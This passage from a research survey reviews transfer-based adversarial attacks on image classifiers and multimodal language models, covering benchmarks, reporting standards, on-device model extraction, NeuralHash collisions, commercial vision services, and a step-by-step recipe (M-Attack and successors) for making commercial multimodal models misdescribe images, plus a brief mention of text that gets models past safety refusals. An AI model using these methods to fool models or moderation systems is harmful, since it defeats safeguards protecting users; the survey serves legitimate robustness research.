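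Differences in budget affect the results for two other defenses. RFA was the only attack that substantially raised the error rates of the two models with L∞ adversarial training, and it used twice the budget they were trained for. PubDef was designed for a budget of 4/255. At four times that budget, its error rate was 48.7% under PGD and 99.3% under the best generator.

PGD succeeded on 98% to 100% of images against defenses that only alter the image, for example by reducing the number of color levels. These defenses seemed nearly useless, but the classifier behind them was most likely the ResNet-50 surrogate itself. In that case the attacker had full access to everything except the alteration, and the test was close to a white-box one. That would explain why PGD succeeded more often against these defenses than against any undefended victim, where it succeeded on at most 79.6% of images.

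### TA-Bench

Most of the results in these studies came from a single surrogate. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark that implements more than 30 methods and uses each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate, with the others as victims. The ten are five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and one network built from fully connected layers.

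The test set contains 5,000 images that all ten networks classify correctly. This excludes errors on clean images, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus the network's accuracy on the attacked images. The drawback is that these images are probably easier to classify than average and may be harder to attack. Each new victim network would also require a new selection of images.

Partly for that reason, Li and colleagues report the victims' accuracy instead of a success rate, which makes it easier to add victims later. If a new victim misclassifies some of the 5,000 images even when they are unaltered, its accuracy under attack combines those errors with the ones the attack caused. Reporting its accuracy on the unaltered images as well makes it possible to account for this.

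For each of the ten surrogates, they average the accuracy over the victims, then report the mean, highest and lowest of these averages. An attack that works well only from ResNet-50 would have a wide gap between the highest and lowest, which a test with one surrogate can't reveal. They also found that transformers were generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for methods that change the loss or the backward pass.

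Next, they searched for the best combination of image transformations and update rules, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 100 steps and one altered copy per step. The best combination used random noise, dropping patches of the perturbation, DI's resizing, translation and a form of momentum. It lowered the victim models' mean accuracy to 42.42%, so it succeeded on about 57.6% of images.

Swapping the form of momentum changed that figure by at most 0.04 points, although the variants differ visibly when tested alone. Adding SI's scaling raised the victims' accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%, so both made the attack slightly weaker. These results separately support DI's strong performance. They also suggest that an improvement over plain iterated FGSM may disappear when an attacker already uses other techniques. Li and colleagues recommend testing new methods on top of a strong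 combination.

They also tested the effect of preprocessing, a step that many studies skip. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, and the attacker doesn't know exactly how. When each victim used its normal preprocessing, mean accuracy under iterated FGSM from ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, or by about an eighth.

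Saving the image can also affect the result. Attack programs compute with fractions that an ordinary image file can't store. After four net steps of 1.6/255, a pixel is 6.4 brightness levels from its original value, but the file stores a change of 6. JPEG compression changes the pixels further and can push the perturbation over the budget. Wang and colleagues found several studies that had tested the unsaved, fractional versions, and recommend saving every adversarial example in a standard format before testing it.

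They also warn that results reported for "ResNet-50" in two papers may come from attacks on different models, because a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet parameters with more robust versions.

### What a comparable report must state

Two success rates are comparable only if both reports give the following details:

- The number of test images, how the researchers selected them, and each victim's clean accuracy on them.
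- What counts as a success: any wrong label, any changed label or a chosen one. For a model that answers in free text, this includes who or what judged the answers.
- The images in the denominator, and whether the surrogate had to fail on them first.
- The norm and the budget, with a measure of how visible the changes are.
- The exact parameters and training data of the surrogates and victims. In TransferBench, the resemblance between surrogate and victim mattered more than the method.
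- Whether an average over models includes the surrogate.
- The number of steps, the step size, the copies per step and the total computation, ideally with a curve of success against steps.
- The victim's preprocessing and the file format of the altered images.
- The result for every image before and after the attack, on the surrogate and on the victim. From these, a reader can calculate all four measures in the worked example and the margin of error for any comparison.

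## Attacks on systems in use

Most of the success rates so far come from networks that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. Whether a real product faces a white-box attack or a transfer attack depends mainly on whether the attacker can get its parameters. If the developer has published them, or if they are stored in an app on the attacker's phone, the attacker can compute the input gradient directly.

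### Published parameters and models in phone apps

A service built on an open-weight model gives attackers close to white-box conditions, even if its server only answers queries. They still have to find out or guess which model the service uses.

Many phone apps run a network on the phone itself, so the app contains the model file. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) studies models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Attackers can easily extract such a file and read the network's structure and parameters. But TensorFlow Lite doesn't compute gradients, so earlier attacks used surrogate models even though the attacker had the victim model.

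The paper's tool, REOM, converts the file back into a form that supports gradients. This raised attack success from 10.23% with surrogates to 89.03%, with perturbations a hundred times smaller. The earlier figure was low because of a milder form of gradient masking, in which the file format hid the gradient without making the networks more robust.

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite models in iPhone apps reveal both their structure and their parameters, while models in Apple's Core ML format reveal only their structure. To attack a Core ML model, the researchers look for its counterpart in a TensorFlow format, compute adversarial examples on that counterpart and run them on the Core ML model. This is technically a transfer attack, but if the two files hold the same trained network, their gradients are almost identical and the attack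 should lose very little effectiveness.

An attacker with the model file can also test as many images as they like offline, and the developer sees none of it.

### NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before phones uploaded them to iCloud. The check used NeuralHash, a network that reduces a picture to 96 bits. It computes 128 features, combines them into 96 weighted sums, and records only the sign of each sum. Resizing or recompressing a photo barely changes the sums, so the bits usually stay the same, while two unrelated photos should differ in about half of their bits.

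Apple had already shipped the network in its operating systems, and within two weeks of the announcement a developer had extracted it and published a way to run it in ordinary software. Others soon produced collisions, which are pairs of different images with the same hash. Two images would almost never collide by chance, because a 96-bit hash has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. But an attacker who has the network's parameters can find a collision with an ordinary targeted attack. The final step of the hash keeps only the sign of each sum, so it has no useful derivative, but the sums themselves do, and the attacker can use them to push each sum towards the sign it needs.

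A collision alone would not have gotten an innocent person reported. Apple said the extracted version was not final and that an account would need about 30 matches. Its servers would then compare the matching images using a second, secret hash, and a person would review any that passed. An attacker with white-box access to the first hash would therefore have needed the same images to transfer to the second. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 without launching the system, so these safeguards never faced a real attack.

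### Commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial image-recognition services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud) and Baidu Cloud. They combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth, pre-training and training data, to make 180 settings. In each setting they altered the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples.

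Errors were difficult to define because these services return several labels at once, from much larger vocabularies than ImageNet's. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%, all of which are correct. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class and service. They counted an image as misclassified if the service returned no accepted label above a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two.

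They also recorded how often a service returned the wrong label that the surrogate had given. The averages below cover the ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassified | Returned the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Each average describes an attacker who picks a setting at random, so a skilled attacker would do better. On the other hand, the rates count all images sent, including any that the service would have misclassified without an attack. Some matches in the last column may also be labels that fit the original photo. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because the numbers depend on the classes, accepted labels and thresholds.

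Single-step FGSM caused about 7 percentage points more errors than PGD and about 12 more than Carlini and Wagner's attack. This fits the earlier finding that iterated attacks overfit the surrogate. But the study found that success depended much more on the L2 size of the perturbation than on its L∞ size, so part of FGSM's advantage probably came from its larger perturbations.

Some advice from laboratory studies did not hold for systems in use. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates worked better, but on the object photographs the depth of the surrogate ResNet made almost no difference. No single surrogate architecture was best.

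Zhao and colleagues' later test on Google Cloud Vision, described earlier, produced much higher success rates, such as 55% for PGD. Some of their attacks were stronger, but their criterion for success was also looser, since they counted any change in the top label. If a perturbation had moved "Sphere" above "Sports" for the baseball, Zhao and colleagues would have counted this as a success, but Mao and colleagues would not. Sending the same photos with random noise of equal size would show how often the top label changes without an attack.

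### Making a model describe a different picture

Multimodal models answer in sentences, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose a target from. The usual targeted attack instead tries to make the model describe a different image from the one it is shown, chosen by the attacker. It changes the features that the vision encoder passes to the language model.

Many multimodal models use a CLIP encoder or a similar one, and several CLIP encoders are public. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar lists of features, called embeddings. Two pictures of kites therefore have similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match.

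M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced, fits the perturbation as follows:

1. Take a source photo, say of a dog, and a target photo, say of a kite.
2. Crop a random region from the source, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge it to full size. The target can be cropped in the same way or left whole.
3. Run both through three public CLIP encoders and compute the cosine between their embeddings in each.
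4. Average the three cosines and compute the gradient with respect to the source's pixels.
5. Move each pixel by about 1/255 in the direction that raises the average, and clip the total change to 16/255.
6. Repeat this 300 times, then send the altered photo to the commercial model and ask what it shows.

With f₁ to f_m for the encoders, and T and T′ for the random crops, the attacker is looking for

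$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T,T'}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T(x+\delta)),\,f_j(T'(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big]$$

Suppose an encoder had two features, "dog" and "kite". The source image's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and the target's is (0.1, 0.9), so their cosine similarity is 0.22. If the perturbation moves the source to (0.4, 0.7), the similarity rises to 0.92. A person still sees a dog, but the language model receives features that mostly indicate a kite. The attacker computes the perturbation without using the commercial model and relies on that model's encoder representing dogs and kites in a similar way.

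Without the crops, the altered photo's embedding came closest to the target's, but the attack did worst on commercial models. This is the same overfitting problem described earlier, and the crops help in much the same way as input transformations. Cropping the source was essential, but cropping the target made little difference.

When two older attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, about three quarters of the model's answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The perturbation had disrupted the model's interpretation of the image without producing a clear alternative.

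### M-Attack's results by model and budget

The main tests used 100 source photos. Each commercial model described both the altered photo and the target, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
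| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

AnyAttack, the best earlier attack in the comparison, reached 42%, 48% and 23% at 16/255. M-Attack also succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4.5, 94% with the reasoning model o1 and 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning gave little protection, probably because the model reasons from features the encoder has already got wrong.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter test, for which they labeled each target picture by hand with keywords such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images, more than half of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for only 13%.

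### FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA

Two attacks from 2026 keep this basic method but also compare the images patch by patch. CLIP encoders divide an image into patches and compute features for each patch as well as a summary of the whole image, but M-Attack uses only the summary.

FRA-Attack, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for what distinguishes the patches from one another. With $e_n$ for the features of patch n and P for the number of patches, it computes

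$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n\cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(n+\frac12\Big)k\Big]$$

For k = 0, this is the sum over all patches, which the summary already covers. For higher k, it measures how the features vary across the image. If two patches have the values 3 and 1 for some feature, F₀ is 4 and F₁ is about 1.4. Adding 5 to both patches raises F₀ to 14 and leaves F₁ unchanged. FRA-Attack drops the terms with low k, picks the ten strongest of the rest and matches them between the two pictures.

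It also filters the input gradient before each step. The filter multiplies each component of the gradient by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where d runs from 0 for the slowest changes across the image to 1 for the finest. Slow changes stay almost intact, and about 35% remains halfway along the scale. This is meant to remove detail specific to the surrogates. On GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time with the filter and 39.0% without it. On Gemini 3 Flash, it did slightly better without the filter.

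Later in 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced IAU-FOA. The attack sorts each picture's patches into ten groups by the similarity of their features, then pairs the groups across the two pictures at the lowest total mismatch, a method known as optimal transport. Suppose the source has groups for sky and dog, and the target has groups for sky and kite. If the mismatches are 0.1 for sky with sky, 0.6 for dog with kite, 0.8 for sky with kite and 0.9 for dog with sky, the pairing with the lowest total matches sky with sky and dog with kite. The attack then changes the dog so that its encoder features are closer to the kite's. Groups without a good match have less influence on the attack.

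At every step, IAU-FOA also averages gradients over five copies of the image with different brightness and color balance. Turning this off lowered average success on six commercial models from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the patch matching instead lowered it to 69.2%.

| | M-Attack | FRA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Surrogates | Three CLIP encoders | The same three | The same three, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B |
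| Image pairs in the main test | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judge | Language model, score above 0.3 | GPT-4o, score above 0.5 | GPT-4o, score of at least 0.5 |

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five recent commercial models with IAU-FOA and the two strongest older attacks in their comparison. The older attacks were M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack, and MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of encoder.

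| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA and FRA-Attack can be roughly compared, though the paper doesn't do so, because both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 as baselines. Each baseline's scores in the two studies were within two points of each other, so the test conditions were probably similar.

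| Attack | GPT-5.4, Yuan | GPT-5.4, Jia | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 21.9% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| Each study's own attack | 44.5% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

On this evidence, IAU-FOA does far better than FRA-Attack against GPT-5.4 and about as well against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two extra surrogates IAU-FOA uses may explain some of the lead, although they don't seem to have helped the older attacks.

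Attacks succeed more often when they use several surrogates. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack succeeded on 6% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 23% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. With three encoders, the rates on a set of 100 pairs were 43%, 82% and 55%. In the scaling study described earlier, success also grew with the number of image encoders.

Results on 100 pairs are useful for comparing attacks tested on the same pairs, but the absolute rates could be well off. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% over six commercial models on 100 pairs and 75.0% over the same models on 1,000. The 100 pairs were probably easier, since M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also did about ten points better on them. Tuning could also have inflated IAU-FOA's higher figure, because its developers chose their settings on 100 pairs.

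### How similar is similar enough

The judge's threshold can change the result more than the choice of attack does. Both 2026 studies instructed GPT-4o to score two descriptions 0.3 to 0.5 if they are related but not highly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 if they have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail, and 1.0 if they are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues report FRA-Attack's success at four thresholds.

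| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |

The same altered images therefore have a success rate of either 75% or 4% on GPT-5.4. The rate at 0.9 ranged from 3.3% to 15.0% across the commercial models in the study.

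The extremes are hard to interpret without a reference point. A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, because a model that describes the target photo twice in different words might not reach it either. Scoring two descriptions of the same unaltered photo would show the highest rate that any attack could be expected to reach.

A threshold as low as 0.3 counts some coincidental matches as successes. Four older attacks that almost never reached 0.5 on the commercial models still reached 0.3 on up to 9% of pairs. The effect was stronger on the open model Gemma 3 27B, where one of the four, AdvDiffVLM, reached 0.3 on 68.0% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for FRA-Attack. Another, AttackVLM, reached 0.9 on 10.0% of pairs, compared with 9.5% for FRA-Attack. Since these older attacks hardly worked on any other model, Gemma's descriptions were probably similar to each other whatever the image showed. Pairing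 each target with an unaltered source photo would reveal such cases.

### Attacks on text

An attack on a text classifier replaces words instead of adjusting pixels. The classifier first turns each word w into a list of numbers $e_w$, also called an embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to that list, just as for an image. Replacing w with another word w′ then changes the loss by approximately

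$$\Delta\ell\approx(e_{w'}-e_w)\cdot g$$

Suppose a sentiment classifier with two-dimensional embeddings correctly labels "a dull film" as negative. The embedding of "dull" is (−0.8, 0.2), and the gradient at that word is (1.0, −0.5).

| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | (−0.9, 0.1) | −0.05 |
| lifeless | (−0.4, 0.0) | 0.50 |
| brilliant | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.95 |

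"Brilliant" has the largest effect, but it makes the review positive, so a changed prediction would be correct. "Lifeless" is the better candidate because it keeps the meaning and still raises the loss. The attacker runs the classifier on the best few candidates because the approximation is poor for a change as large as replacing a whole word.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word review has about 600,000 possible single-word replacements. One gradient computation is enough to rank them all, whereas trying each one would take about 600,000 runs of the classifier.

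An L∞ budget doesn't work on embeddings either, because the points between words have no meaning. Moving "dull" from (−0.8, 0.2) to (−0.79, 0.19) gives a vector that matches no word, so the attacker can't type it, and projecting it to the nearest word gives "dull" again. A budget large enough to reach other words wouldn't preserve the meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings. The remaining option is the word count described earlier, with a separate check that the meaning has been preserved.

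Altered text can also make language models answer requests they were trained to refuse for safety reasons, and some of this text transfers between models.

### What laboratory tests leave out

**Preprocessing.** A test through a commercial service includes any resizing the provider does, but usually omits earlier changes to the image, such as compression by a messaging app or a screenshot. Both 2026 studies simulated some of these changes on 100 pairs. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, while a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, lowered it to 60.5%.

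FRA-Attack was unaffected by JPEG compression and by cropping away a tenth of the image's width and height, but a light blur cut its average success rate on three models from about 60% to 18%. The blur result doesn't fit well with Yuan and colleagues' argument that their gradient filter produces smoother perturbations that survive such defenses. An attacker who expected blurring could add it to the attack's random transformations, so a fixed blur may protect less than it did in this test.

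**Model updates.** An attack that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, but newer models aren't always harder to attack. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o in 2025 and on 55.4% with GPT-5.4 in 2026. Over the same period, its success rate on Anthropic's models rose from 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies used different image pairs, but that can hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions.

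The studies record only the model's output. A real service may also compare that output with other information, limit suspicious accounts, or pass doubtful cases to a person, as Apple planned to do. Account limits work best against attackers who need many attempts, but a transfer attack can succeed on the first image.

The tests count an attack as a success only if the model's description resembles the target, so they may understate the risk to moderation systems. Someone trying to get a banned picture past such a system only needs it to miss what the picture shows, and any harmless description will do. Someone who wants a model to read a different amount on an invoice needs exact details, and the results at a threshold of 0.9 suggest that this is much harder. Yuan and colleagues say that FRA-Attack isn't designed for images with a lot of text, and they tested only descriptions, not questions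 about an image or longer conversations.
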